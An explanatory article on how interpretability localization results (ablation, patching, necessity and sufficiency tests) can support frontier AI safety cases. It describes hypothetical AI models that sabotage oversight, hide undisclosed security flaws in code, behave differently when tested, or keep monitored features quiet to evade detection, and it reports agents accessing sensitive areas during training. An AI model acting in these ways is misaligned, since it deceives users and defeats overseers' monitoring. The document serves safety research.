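# Evidence standards for localization results in frontier AI safety cases

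## What are localization results and safety cases?

A localization result is a finding that a particular part of an AI model causes a particular behaviour on a stated set of inputs. Such results come from mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of a neural network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. A safety case, which comes from safety engineering, is a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, have begun to write safety cases, but tests of behaviour alone leave a gap in them. A model can pass a test for reasons nobody knows, including that it behaves differently when tested. If researchers could identify the part of the model that produces a dangerous behaviour,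 a developer might base part of its safety case on that finding. How strong the finding must be to justify this is an open question.

### From text to internal activity

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between token positions, so that the vector for a verb can pick up whether its subject was singular or plural. It consists of several attention heads that run side by side, each with its own pattern of which positions draw on which. The other block, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately. Both blocks add their output to a running total, the residual stream. Arora, Wu and colleagues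 (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the step at layer i as

rᵢ = rᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ + mᵢ

where r is the residual stream, a the attention output and m the MLP output. After the last layer the model converts the total into a score, or logit, for every token that could come next.

A model's weights stay fixed while it runs, but its internal activity, the intermediate numbers it computes, changes with every input. Researchers with access to the weights can record any of these numbers, or overwrite them and observe how the output changes, and localization depends on being able to do this.

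### What counts as a component

A component is any part of a model that a researcher can single out and change, such as a layer, an attention head, or a neuron. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) defines a neuron as a single unit that takes inputs from several other units and outputs one number. In a transformer, a neuron is usually a hidden unit of an MLP block. When it fires, it adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by the strength of its activation.

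A component does not have to match any unit of the architecture. It can be a direction, which is a pattern across many of the numbers in a layer. The strength of that pattern on a given input is also a number, which researchers can read or change. A feature is a direction that researchers interpret as representing one concept. Researchers usually find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to reconstruct a layer's activity from a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. *Towards Monosemanticity*, a 2023 study from the AI company Anthropic, decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including separate ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. The reconstruction is never exact, and an error term holds the activity that no feature accounts for.

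A circuit is a set of components, and the connections between them, that researchers say carries out one task. Arora and colleagues treat it as a small subgraph of the model's whole computation. The nodes are neurons or features, and the edges represent how strongly one node influences another. A neuron counts as a separate node at each token position, and the nodes and edges can differ between inputs.

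Researchers disagree about which of these units to use, and the disagreement became prominent in late 2026. Most of the field had given up on single neurons because many looked polysemantic, meaning they responded to unrelated things. The best-known example, a neuron in the image model InceptionV1, fired for cat faces and the fronts of cars. The standard explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts together. Researchers would then have to separate the concepts, for instance with a sparse autoencoder, before studying them. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was a misreading and that the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape common to both. Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neuron poles (the positive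 and negative activations of a neuron, taken separately) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the figures depend on the threshold for counting weak activations and on what counts as "one thing".

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports both enthusiasm and scorn for the essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought it was little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals.

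More systematic evidence followed in November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small sub-networks. They switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in those sub-networks on every pass, and the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. They also found that most neurons have a single role or one that far outweighs the others, though they acknowledge that some are genuinely polysemantic. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, from Anthropic's fellows programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the output instead of what makes them fire. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

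The sparsity figure has not generalized well. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models with the same permitted 2.9% rise in loss. Within each family of dense models, larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number of them. The smallest Gemma 3 model needs about 14,000 neurons per token and the largest about 286,000. Even in the model that Tigges and colleagues used, the share kept under their own rule is about 18%, counting the always-on sub-network that they had left untouched.

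An analyst may understand what each neuron represents and still be unable to localize a behaviour to any one of them. Shone and Dunlap report that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, even though the neurons involved generally represent concepts related to that fact. The choice of unit also changes how compact a result looks. Arora and colleagues traced subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B and needed circuits about 100 times smaller when they analysed the MLP block's hidden neurons than when they analysed its output. With a better method for scoring each neuron's influence, about 200 neurons reproduced the behaviour almost completely, a circuit as small as those built from autoencoder features. A claim that "a small part of the model" causes a behaviour therefore means little unless the analyst names the unit.

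### Ablation, patching and steering

Ablation removes a component's contribution. The researcher runs the model but overwrites the component's activity with zero, with its average over some dataset, or with its value on another input, then compares the model's behaviour with and without the change. Zero is the simplest choice, but it can put the rest of the network in a state that never occurs in normal use, and this alone may break the behaviour. Arora and colleagues mostly use the average.

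Activation patching copies a component's activity from one run of the model into another. In the agreement test, for example, the prompt "The parents" calls for "are" and "The parent" calls for "is". The researcher records a neuron's activity on the second prompt and writes it into the run on the first. If the model now leans towards "is", that neuron carries information about grammatical number. Researchers usually measure the shift using the difference between the two verbs' logits. Patching needs pairs of inputs that differ in the right way, and for many behaviours of interest nobody knows how to write them.

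Steering adds or subtracts a direction in the model's activations to change its behaviour in a chosen way. The direction may come from a sparse autoencoder, labelled examples, or a neuron's output vector. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neuron output vectors steered open models about as well as trained methods did. Successful steering shows that a direction can produce the behaviour, but not that the model uses it when it isn't being steered. The formal tests of necessity and sufficiency are meant to settle whether it does.

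### Safety cases

Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the safety case in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). It later spread to aerospace, carmaking, healthcare and the management of high-rise buildings. Safety cases are part of a style of regulation in which the regulator sets a goal and the operator argues that it has met it, instead of following a fixed list of rules. In 2024, *Safety cases for frontier AI* argued that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. The UK's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research programme the same year, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since written them into their safety frameworks.

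Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, apply to AI a common layout made up of claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that is true or false, such as "the model cannot carry out this harmful task". Evidence is an artefact that establishes facts, such as a set of test results. An argument is the reasoning that explains why the evidence bears on the claim. Writers tend to leave out the argument. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published template for AI that places evidence directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, with no reasoning to connect them. An ablation chart presented with the claim "we found the cause" and no argument would have the same defect. In Lee and colleagues' scheme, a localization result is mechanistic evidence and most naturally supports a causal argument.

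Some claims in a safety case are load-bearing: if one of them fails, the conclusion goes with it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) offers a clear specimen. It concerns a system that developers train through debate, a game in which AI systems argue and a human judges, and the developer must defend four claims:

1. Training has come close to an equilibrium of the game.
2. Near such an equilibrium the system makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases.
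3. The error rate will not drift past a set limit during deployment.
4. At that error rate the system cannot cause unacceptable outcomes.

The developer needs all four to be true. Suppose a reviewer gives each a 90% chance of being true and treats them as independent. The chance that all four are true is then 0.9⁴, or about 66%. If the reviewer finds that the third rests on one weak experiment and lowers its chance to 50%, the total drops to about 36%, and more work on the other three cannot raise it above 50%. The system might still be safe, but the argument no longer gives much reason to think so.

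Lee and colleagues explain why safety cases are harder to make for AI. An aircraft control system has a specification, and its engineers can trace a hazard to a part, but developers discover what a large model can do after they have trained it, and its behaviour shifts with prompts, fine-tuning and updates. Feakins and colleagues accept this difficulty but object that AI developers mostly assemble the case at the end, so that a system counts as safe because nobody found a problem before release. Aircraft, they argue, are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development. Older industries call a case that only ratifies a decision "paper safety".

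### OpenAI's guidelines for training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28, 2026) applies the safety case earlier, to the training run itself. It calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

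The guidelines have three parts. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the technical part covers alignment training, containment and monitoring. Developers should review training data and repair flawed training environments so that models do not learn to win points by cheating, and should track whether a model recognises tests and adjusts to them. They should harden the sandboxes models run in and keep tamper-proof records of what agents do there. Monitors should catch known kinds of misbehaviour, and if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the affected run should pause automatically.

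The second part is human review. A colleague who did not help write the safety case looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent report, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check whether the case is sound. IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) adds that developers should be able to trace every downstream use of a misaligned model, such as generating data or grading other models. The same article reports that OpenAI had just paused training of its newest models after a growing number of reports that agents had gained access to sensitive areas and behaved unexpectedly.

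The third part covers investigations after serious incidents, and here the guidelines come closest to localization. Researchers should look for root causes through targeted ablation or resampling experiments, and OpenAI says that findings should become public once an investigation ends. But in 卜's account, these investigations study the dynamics of training. Ablation here probably means leaving out an ingredient of training, such as one dataset, to see whether the bad behaviour still develops. Switching off a component in a finished model is a different experiment, and a reader of a safety case would need to know which one the developer had run. None of the requirements 卜 lists calls for a localization result.

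### The feature F example

In a hypothetical example, a company's coding model sometimes inserts security flaws into working programs without mentioning them. Analysts train a sparse autoencoder on the model's activations and find a feature, F, that is active when this happens. They announce that F causes the flaws.

In that form nobody can check the claim. A full statement has six parts:

| Part | The feature F claim |
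|---|---|
| Component | Feature F, one entry in a named sparse autoencoder trained on the residual stream after layer 30 |
| Behaviour | The model writes working code with an exploitable security flaw and does not disclose it |
| Measure | The share of programs in which two reviewers, who do not know whether F was on or off, confirm such a flaw |
| Inputs | 2,000 requests for Python web-server code, none of them used in finding F |
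| Model version | One saved checkpoint, with the system prompt and sampling settings that the company used |
| Intervention | Replace F's activity at every token with its average over ordinary coding requests |

Suppose the intervention lowers the share of flawed programs from 6% to 0.5%. The company can say that, on these inputs and in this checkpoint, replacing F with its average cut the number of programs with confirmed hidden flaws from 120 to 10. It might cite that result to argue that the model is safe to release with F switched off.

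Each part of the table limits the claim. Another round of training produces a new checkpoint, in which the direction labelled F may no longer have the same effect. The inputs do not include requests for C code for a medical device. If the reviewers miss subtle flaws, the 0.5% figure covers only obvious ones. The model wrote the 10 remaining flawed programs while F was held at a constant value, so F's activity on those requests cannot have caused them.

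## What could a localization result be used to argue?

The company that found feature F could use localization in a safety case in at least five ways. It could monitor F for signs of trouble, remove F, or attribute an incident to F. It could also use similar tools to check whether its behavioural tests are trustworthy, or report that it examined the model's internals and found nothing alarming. These uses rely on similar experiments but require very different claims to be true. In the table, Y is the behaviour from the earlier example, in which the model writes working code with a security flaw and doesn't disclose the flaw.

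| Use | What the developer would write | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Y cannot happen without F firing | On every request in deployment, if the model does Y, F rises above the alarm threshold |
| Removal | We took F out, so Y is gone | On every request in deployment, the model without F does not do Y |
| Diagnosis | This incident came from F and not from a hidden goal | On this request, the model would not have done Y if F had stayed at its ordinary level, and no hidden goal switched F on |
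| Checking behavioural tests | Suppressing evaluation awareness leaves behaviour unchanged | The model does Y no more often when it fails to recognise a test than when it recognises one |
| Corroboration | We looked inside and found nothing alarming | If the model were dangerous, this search would probably have found a sign of it |

### Monitoring and removal

Both of these uses need a claim about every route to Y, meaning every chain of internal steps that ends in the behaviour. Suppose that F produces 110 of the 120 flawed programs and an unnoticed component, G, produces the other 10. A monitor on F may miss those 10, and removing F will not prevent them. Even one of them refutes the claim that Y cannot happen without F firing. It does not affect a diagnosis of any of the other 110, because the cause of one flaw does not depend on how the model produces another.

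The setting of the safety case limits what "every route" covers. Under the British defence standard that UK AISI quotes, the system has to be safe only "for a given application in a given environment". If the company offers its model only for Python web code, it can ignore a route that opens only when users request C code, as long as it can block those requests.

A monitor on F can work even if F does not cause Y, just as a smoke alarm can detect a fire that the smoke did not cause. Causal evidence still matters because it gives a reason to expect the link between F and Y to last. If Y stops whenever analysts suppress F, then Y depends on F being active, so the monitor has an active F to detect when Y occurs. A feature that merely accompanied the flaws in testing could stop activating on unfamiliar requests while the flaws continued.

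Even so, an ablation result does not measure how well a monitor would work. The model in the example wrote 10 flawed programs with F held at its average. In the unmodified model, F may well fire on those same requests, in which case the monitor would catch flaws that removal fails to prevent. If weak activity in F is enough to produce a flaw but the alarm threshold is higher, removal would prevent the flaw and the monitor would miss it. The company therefore has to count how many of the unmodified model's 120 flawed programs involved F crossing the threshold. Even if all of them did, the miss rate could still be as high as about 2.5% (the usual upper bound at 95% confidence is three divided by the number of cases), and that bound applies only to requests like the ones tested.

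Removal may also be incomplete, because a model may represent one concept in several places. *The Story So Far*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of researchers who record a model's activity while it processes text about cats. They may find one direction for "cat" when the model has several, for cats as pets, cats in biology and cats as a metaphor. The essay considers this unlikely for cats but more likely for harder subjects such as ethical reasoning. F might likewise represent flaws in database queries, while an unrelated direction represents errors in checking passwords. The company would remove F, see the database flaws disappear and have no warning that the password errors remained. It would also be shipping a modified model, so any safety tests it ran before the change would have been on a different system.

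### Diagnosis

Diagnosing an incident requires much less evidence. Suppose a customer reports that the model wrote a program with a flaw that lets an attacker run commands on a database. The company runs the same request 200 times with F intact, and 80 of the programs have the flaw. It then runs the request 200 times with F held at its average, and 3 of the programs have the flaw. This is good evidence that F caused the incident, even if the model has a dozen other ways of producing insecure code.

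The words "and not from a hidden goal" are harder to support, because a hidden goal could act through F. F might fire when a request resembles old programming tutorials full of insecure examples, which would point to poor training data. Or it might fire when the request mentions a particular competitor, which would be far more worrying. Ablating F removes the flaw in both cases, so the experiment cannot distinguish between them. To do that, analysts would have to find out what activates F, which is a separate localization problem.

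Readers can also easily take a diagnosis as a removal claim. They will read "F caused the incident, and we have since removed F" as an assurance that the flaws won't come back, even though it is worded as a report on one event. Rerunning one request 200 times does not support that assurance.

### Checking tests and corroborating them

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, whether the model states it or only represents it internally. It could make the 0.5% figure in the example unreliable, because a model that recognised the 2,000 requests as a test might have written cleaner code than it would for a customer. Suppose the analysts find another feature, E, that is active when the model treats a request as a test, and they suppress E and run the 2,000 requests again.

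If the share of flawed programs jumps to 4%, the original test probably understated how often the model writes flawed code. The analysts should still check that the intervention didn't simply damage the model, for instance by pushing the model equally hard in a random direction and confirming that its code does not get worse in the same way. If the share stays at 0.5%, the model's behaviour may not depend on whether it recognises a test, or the model may recognise tests in some way that doesn't involve E. To argue for the first explanation, which is the reassuring one, the company again needs a claim about every route, this time that every route to recognising a test involves E. It could make that claim more credible by training a model to behave well only under testing, suppressing E in that model, and showing that it then behaves badly during tests.

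Leaving F in the model gives the analysts a second measurement. They can check whether F becomes more active when they suppress E, which might reveal a change that the human reviewers miss.

Corroboration asks least of a localization result, and it also contributes least. How much a clean search is worth depends on how likely the search was to find a problem that existed. Write p for the chance, before the search, that the model is dangerous, and d for the chance that the search finds the danger if there is one. Assuming that the search never raises a false alarm, the chance of danger after a clean result is

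p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

If a search finds nothing, a p of 10% falls to about 1% when the search catches 90% of problems, to about 5% when it catches half, and to 9.5% when it catches 5%. So if the company searches its next checkpoint and finds nothing like F, a reviewer should ask how often its analysts find such features in models where someone has planted them.

Modest evidence of this kind can contribute to a safety case that combines many considerations. Anthropic published such a case in October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk of harmful autonomous action by the company's deployed models very low but not fully negligible. In a talk on the exercise, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Bowman (2025) called the traditional approach, with its three pillars of capability, alignment and control,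 inadequate for today's models.

### Anthropic's interpretability sketch

A year before that report, in November 2024, Roger Grosse worked out a monitoring argument in *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*, on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog. ASL-4 is a level on Anthropic's scale of AI risk for models that could, for example, give catastrophic help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, or carry out AI research on their own. The sketches address the danger that such a capable model might also sabotage the tests and monitoring meant to keep it safe. One relies on interpretability, another on control (limiting the harm that even a hostile model could do), and the third on showing that training does not reward deception. Grosse presents them as hypothetical examples, not company policy. The experiments in the interpretability sketch are also imaginary, although he describes them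 in the past tense, as a future developer would.

The central claim, C1.1, is that the model cannot sabotage the organisation or undermine oversight "without triggering our feature-based monitoring" and a detailed analysis of the session. This is a monitoring claim in its strongest form. It holds only if all of the following are true:

1. Whenever the model attempts sabotage, its internal activity contains features that mark the attempt.
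2. The developer has found those features.
3. Features that were necessary for sabotage in test models are also necessary for it in the deployed model.
4. The model cannot keep the features quiet and carry on with the sabotage.
5. When the monitor raises an alarm, people recognise the sabotage and stop it in time.

**Finding the features.** Grosse's monitor relies most on "features of high concern", such as an intent to carry out a harmful plan. If these features fire more than a handful of times in deployment, the developer withdraws the model and goes back to a weaker one. That rule allows very few false alarms. If F were on the list and fired on one harmless request in 100,000, a service with 10 million requests a day would get 100 false alarms on its first day.

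So the features must be nearly inactive in ordinary use, which makes them hard to find. Goldowsky-Dill, in *Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill's Shortform*, points out that dictionary learning (the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders) generally learns only features that occur in the data it is given. The developer would have to look beyond normal use. It could learn the features on the base model, before safety training, and hope that they carry over. It could also record the model's activity while the model reads transcripts of harmful behaviour that it did not write, or perturb the model's internal activity until it misbehaves. Instructing the model to behave badly probably isn't enough, because a safe model ought to refuse to do anything catastrophic. All of these methods rely on features from an artificial setting working in a real one. Goldowsky-Dill thinks it may be possible to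 show that this is likely, but difficult to become highly confident of it.

The prospects are better for features that are worrying only in some contexts. For example, a model may lie harmlessly while playing a dishonest car salesman. A "deception" feature learned from that role-play might also fire when the model assures someone that sabotaged code is safe. Goldowsky-Dill adds that the developer would have to test whether it does.

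One of the people behind the sketch replied that finding features of high concern is an open problem and may be impossible. The developer might instead need a circuit, or a rule that combines features, such as one that raises an alarm when "harmful plan" is active but "these are a fictional character's thoughts" is not. For F, the company could make an exception for requests from security teachers who want deliberately vulnerable code. Such a rule would reduce false alarms, but every exception would also create a new way past the monitor. For example, the alarm would miss sabotage that happened to activate the "fictional character" feature.

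**Evidence from model organisms.** A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately train to have a known flaw so that they can test their methods on it. One well-known type is the sleeper agent, which behaves normally until a trigger appears. Grosse imagines a developer who builds several model organisms, switches off the features of concern in each, and finds that the harmful behaviour stops every time. The developer then infers that sabotage needs those features, and that monitoring them will detect it before it happens.

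A check for causal necessity is better evidence than a record of which features were active during sabotage. Mallen, in *All of Alex Mallen's Comments + Replies*, welcomed the check, saying it gives more assurance that the monitor will keep catching sabotage in new situations. But the sketch has only three model organisms. One forum commenter guessed that, after three successes, there would still be roughly a one-in-three chance of complete failure in deployment. By the standard calculation, three successes out of three are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 63%. That calculation also treats the organisms as a random sample of the ways a model can go wrong, but they are the ones researchers knew how to build.

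Another commenter worried about overfitting: analysts who try enough combinations of features on the same few organisms may find a set that stops the bad behaviour only in those organisms. Grosse's best answer to both worries is a "red-blue game", in which a red team tries to build a misaligned model that can defect in some context without setting off the developer's tests. Because the red team is looking for routes around the features, its failure would be stronger evidence for C1.1 than another successful ablation on a model that wasn't built to evade them. Mallen noted that the developer could evaluate other monitors in much the same way, including simple classifiers trained on the model's activity, which would also show whether the features were worth the effort.

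**Hiding from the monitor.** Grosse assumes that a model could not learn to manipulate its own activations unless training rewarded it for doing so, but concedes that nobody has a clear picture of how to justify this assumption. One commenter proposed asking existing models to write a San Francisco travel guide while keeping their Golden Gate Bridge feature as inactive as possible, to see whether larger models are better at it.

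The sketch also forbids using the features in training. *The Story So Far* explains that if developers penalise a model for using a concept, training may move the concept to another direction or spread it over several. A commenter wanted the ban to cover indirect use too. If the company discarded every checkpoint in which F fired and kept the one in which it didn't, it would be selecting for F not firing, and a model can meet that criterion while writing code that is no safer.

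Grosse's hypothetical developer also steers "truth-related" features to make the model confident that it is being tested, or that it is in deployment with nobody watching, and compares its behaviour in the two cases. A commenter doubted that this would work, because a feature for what the model believes is true is hard to separate from features for what other people believe. The commenter also said it isn't obvious that activating such a feature while the model reads "I am not being monitored" would make it act as if that were true.

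An alarm does no good if the people who investigate it miss the problem. One commenter wanted the sketch to state explicitly that developers would recognise egregious behaviour in a flagged session and stop it before it did harm. In the case of F, an alerted reviewer still has to find the flaw in the program.

Grosse does not claim to have closed these gaps. The document's stated limitations include that reliable features of high concern are hard to find, that features may not separate harmless contexts from harmful ones, and that the model organisms may be unrealistic. Grosse concludes that none of the three sketches "fully succeeds" in dealing with sabotage.

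### Can ablation show that a feature is necessary?

The sharpest criticism in the forum discussion concerned the step from ablation to C1.1. The commenter accepted that switching off features in model organisms gives some evidence about which ones contribute to sabotage, but did not see why it should give strong evidence, let alone near certainty that sabotage cannot happen without them. An unknown combination of features might produce the same behaviour, the analysts might have missed a relevant feature, or the cause might be something that features describe poorly. The commenter also expected the evidence to be weaker for more intelligent systems, where it matters most, because they would have more ways to commit sabotage.

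According to a reply in the same thread, the evidence would be persuasive if the feature were necessary in every case of defection across a diverse and realistic set of model organisms, and if the analysts found it with very little optimization on those cases. The second condition addresses the worry about overfitting. If both held, the replier would be more than 80% confident that the feature would catch any particular attempt by a scheming ASL-4 model. Together with convincing proof of guilt and a shutdown, that would cut the risk from the deployment more than fivefold.

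The replier thought such a feature was unlikely to turn up and might raise too many false alarms. The model organisms might also coordinate to mislead the researchers by routing their bad behaviour through one feature, though this seemed hard for models at that level. The replier thought untrusted monitoring, in which developers check outputs with a model they do not trust, might be a better option.

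The reply does not answer the objection to C1.1 as written, because "will catch a given attempt with more than 80% confidence" is a much weaker claim than "cannot happen without triggering the monitor". The value of the weaker claim depends on whether the monitor's failures are independent across attempts. Suppose a model would make 10 attempts at sabotage, and the developer would shut it down the first time the monitor caught it. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of slipping through, the expected number of successes is about 0.25, because the model rarely gets a second try. But in the failure the objection describes, the model's route to sabotage bypasses the feature altogether. Then there is an 80% chance that the monitor catches the first attempt and a 20% chance that it catches none of them, so the expected number of successes is 2. That is still a fivefold reduction from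 the 10 expected without the monitor. In the bad case, though, the monitor never triggers, and the developer sees exactly what it would see if the model were safe.

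## How are necessity and sufficiency tested?

A component is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour stops, or becomes much rarer, when analysts remove the component. It is sufficient if activating it produces the behaviour. *Bigram Subnetworks* (Chang and Bergen, 2025) explains how a circuit can have one property without the other. If only one circuit can perform a particular step of a task, that circuit is necessary but not sufficient, because other parts have to perform the remaining steps. If two circuits can each perform the whole task, either one is sufficient and neither is necessary.

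Researchers sometimes call a component "sufficient" when activating it inside the working model produces the behaviour, and sometimes only when it still produces the behaviour after they remove everything else. Barez and colleagues define the word in the stricter sense, but the test they describe copies the component's activity into a run where the rest of the model is still working. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, caution that success in such a test does not prove that the component could produce the behaviour alone.

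### Pearl's two probabilities

Removing a component seldom stops a behaviour every time, so analysts need to measure how necessary or sufficient the component is. The computer scientist Judea Pearl defined a measure for each property, and Tian and Pearl (2013) work out what can be learned about these measures from data in *Probabilities of Causation*. Let X be the event that feature F is on, and let Y again be the behaviour in which the model writes working code with an undisclosed security flaw.

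PN = P(Y absent had X been off, given X on and Y present)

PS = P(Y present had X been on, given X off and Y absent)

The probability of necessity (PN) and the probability of sufficiency (PS) both concern what would have happened otherwise, given what did happen. In medicine, nobody can observe this directly because a patient either took the drug or did not, and Tian and Pearl show that frequency data alone cannot determine either probability. Analysts of a language model, however, can run the same prompt twice, once with F on and once with F off.

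This works cleanly only if the model's output is reproducible. Models usually pick each token partly at random, so a prompt that leads to a flaw half the time will seem "cured" on half of all reruns, even if nobody has touched F. Analysts can avoid this by always taking the most likely token or by reusing the same random numbers. They can also compare rates, because Tian and Pearl prove that, when nothing confounds the comparison, PN is at least

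1 − 1/RR

where RR, the relative risk, is the rate of Y with X on divided by its rate with X off. In the earlier database incident, 80 of 200 runs had the flaw with F intact and 3 of 200 had it with F held at its average. If F was on in all the intact runs, RR is about 27 and PN is at least 0.96. Courts have often used a relative risk above 2 as the criterion for legal responsibility. At that level PN is above one half, so the exposure more probably than not caused the harm.

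Suppose the company runs 1,000 new prompts with reproducible output. Y occurs on 80 of them. F is on for those 80 and off for the other 920.

| Experiment | Prompts | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate F where F was on and Y occurred | 80 | Y stops on 72 | PN = 72/80 = 0.9 |
| Force F on where F was off and Y was absent | 920 | Y appears on 46 | PS = 46/920 = 0.05 |

A PN of 0.9 supports the diagnosis that a program picked at random from the 80 flawed ones had a 90% chance of being sound without F. It also supports the claim that ablating F removes nine-tenths of the flaws on these prompts. It does not show that Y cannot happen without F, since eight programs were still flawed with F off, perhaps because another component took over. With only 80 cases, sampling error alone means PN could be anywhere from roughly 0.81 to 0.95.

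A PS of 0.05 rules out describing F as a switch for insecure code. Something else must also be present, such as a request that involves a database, and F normally fires only when it is. The low PS does not weaken a removal claim. Taking away oxygen puts out a fire, even though adding oxygen to a room does not start one. The low PS does not weaken the case for using F as a monitor either, since F was on every time the model wrote a flawed program. Tian and Pearl suggest that PS matters to a policy maker who wants to know how dangerous an exposure would be to healthy people who are currently unexposed. The company's equivalent worry is that further training might make F fire on requests where it is now silent. If those requests resembled the 920, about 5% of them would then produce flaws.

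PS also depends on how strongly the analysts activate F. They should set F to a level that it reaches in the 80 flawed programs and report that level. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) mentions experiments that multiply feature values by as much as 15. F might well produce more flaws at 15 times its normal strength, but that result would describe a state the model does not reach by itself.

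The two numbers can be combined into a third, the probability that Y would respond to F both ways:

PNS = P(X on, Y present) × PN + P(X off, Y absent) × PS

The combined figure here is 0.08 × 0.9 + 0.92 × 0.05 = 0.118, or 118 of the 1,000 prompts. But on 46 of those 118, F fires only when forced. A safety case that reported only the combined figure would mix flaws the model writes now with flaws it would write only under intervention.

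### Controls

Ablating F stopped 72 of the 80 flawed programs, but this means little until the company knows what ablating other features would do. Y requires working code, so any ablation that leaves the model unable to program will also make Y disappear. The company can test for this by ablating 100 randomly chosen features one at a time. If these ablations typically stop 60 of the 80 flawed programs, most of F's apparent effect is general damage. If they typically stop two, the effect is specific to F. The random features have to match F in layer and in how often and how strongly they fire, because ablating a rare, weak feature would do little damage whatever its function. The company should also count how many working programs the model writes in each condition.

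Li and colleagues ran an experiment with a good control. Using only artificial strings of symbols, they looked for attention heads that influence how Pythia-410M, a small open model, weighs evidence. They then gave the model sixteen short reports and asked whether more of them supported one state than another. Ablating the eight selected heads cut accuracy by 8.2 percentage points. Ablating random sets with the same number of heads in the same layers cut it by 0.8 points.

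Some components will always rank highest, whether or not they matter specifically to the task, so a ranking needs a control. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, scores each head by the damage its removal does to the target task minus the worst damage it does to any other task. *Characterize Then Distill* (2026) ranks 1,600 attention heads by their effect on a model's decisions as it processes patients' notes, then repeats the whole procedure at points in the text where the model was deciding nothing. Even there, after a standard correction for multiple tests, the procedure identified 309 heads as having a positive effect and 282 as having a negative one, together more than a third of the heads.

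Sufficiency tests need a control as well. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) tests small groups of neurons, including six neurons in six different layers that together handle the agreement between "an" and a following vowel. To test sufficiency, the researchers switch off every other MLP neuron across those layers, apart from 17 that are always on, and measure how much the model's next-token probabilities change. As a control, they then switch off the group too. If the prediction still holds, those layers weren't needed for it, and the first result is not evidence that the group is sufficient.

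Even a well-controlled result does not establish what the component does. The website *Causal Evidence* compares some components to a wire, which computes nothing even though cutting it stops the signal downstream. F might only carry forward a decision that the model made ten layers earlier, and ablating F would still prevent the flaw.

### Measuring a circuit

Measures for testing claims about a whole circuit come largely from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which traced how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John handed a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. The score is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John", averaged over many such sentences. The whole model's score is m(M), and the score of circuit C with everything outside it knocked out is m(C).

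**Faithfulness** is how much of the full model's behaviour the circuit reproduces on its own. The whole model scored 3.56 and the circuit fell short by 0.46, so it was 87% faithful. Later work usually subtracts a baseline, since a model may get a score other than zero even with no useful information. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, do this in three runs:

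1. Run the model on a clean input, such as "The keys on the cabinet", and record its score m(M), here the probability of plural verbs minus that of singular verbs.
2. Run it on a corrupted input, "The key on the cabinet", save all its internal activity, and measure the resulting score m(∅) in the same way.
3. Run it on the clean input again, but feed in the corrupted activity along every connection outside the circuit. The score is now m(C).

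Normalised faithfulness is then

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Suppose the three scores are m(M) = 0.80, m(∅) = −0.70 and m(C) = 0.59. The circuit recovers 1.29 of a possible 1.50, so its faithfulness is 0.86. Hanna and colleagues look for the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85. A faithfulness below 1 implies that the circuit leaves out connections that help with the task, and a faithfulness above 1 suggests that it leaves out connections that hinder the task. These omissions can cancel, so a circuit with a faithfulness of 1 may still be missing connections.

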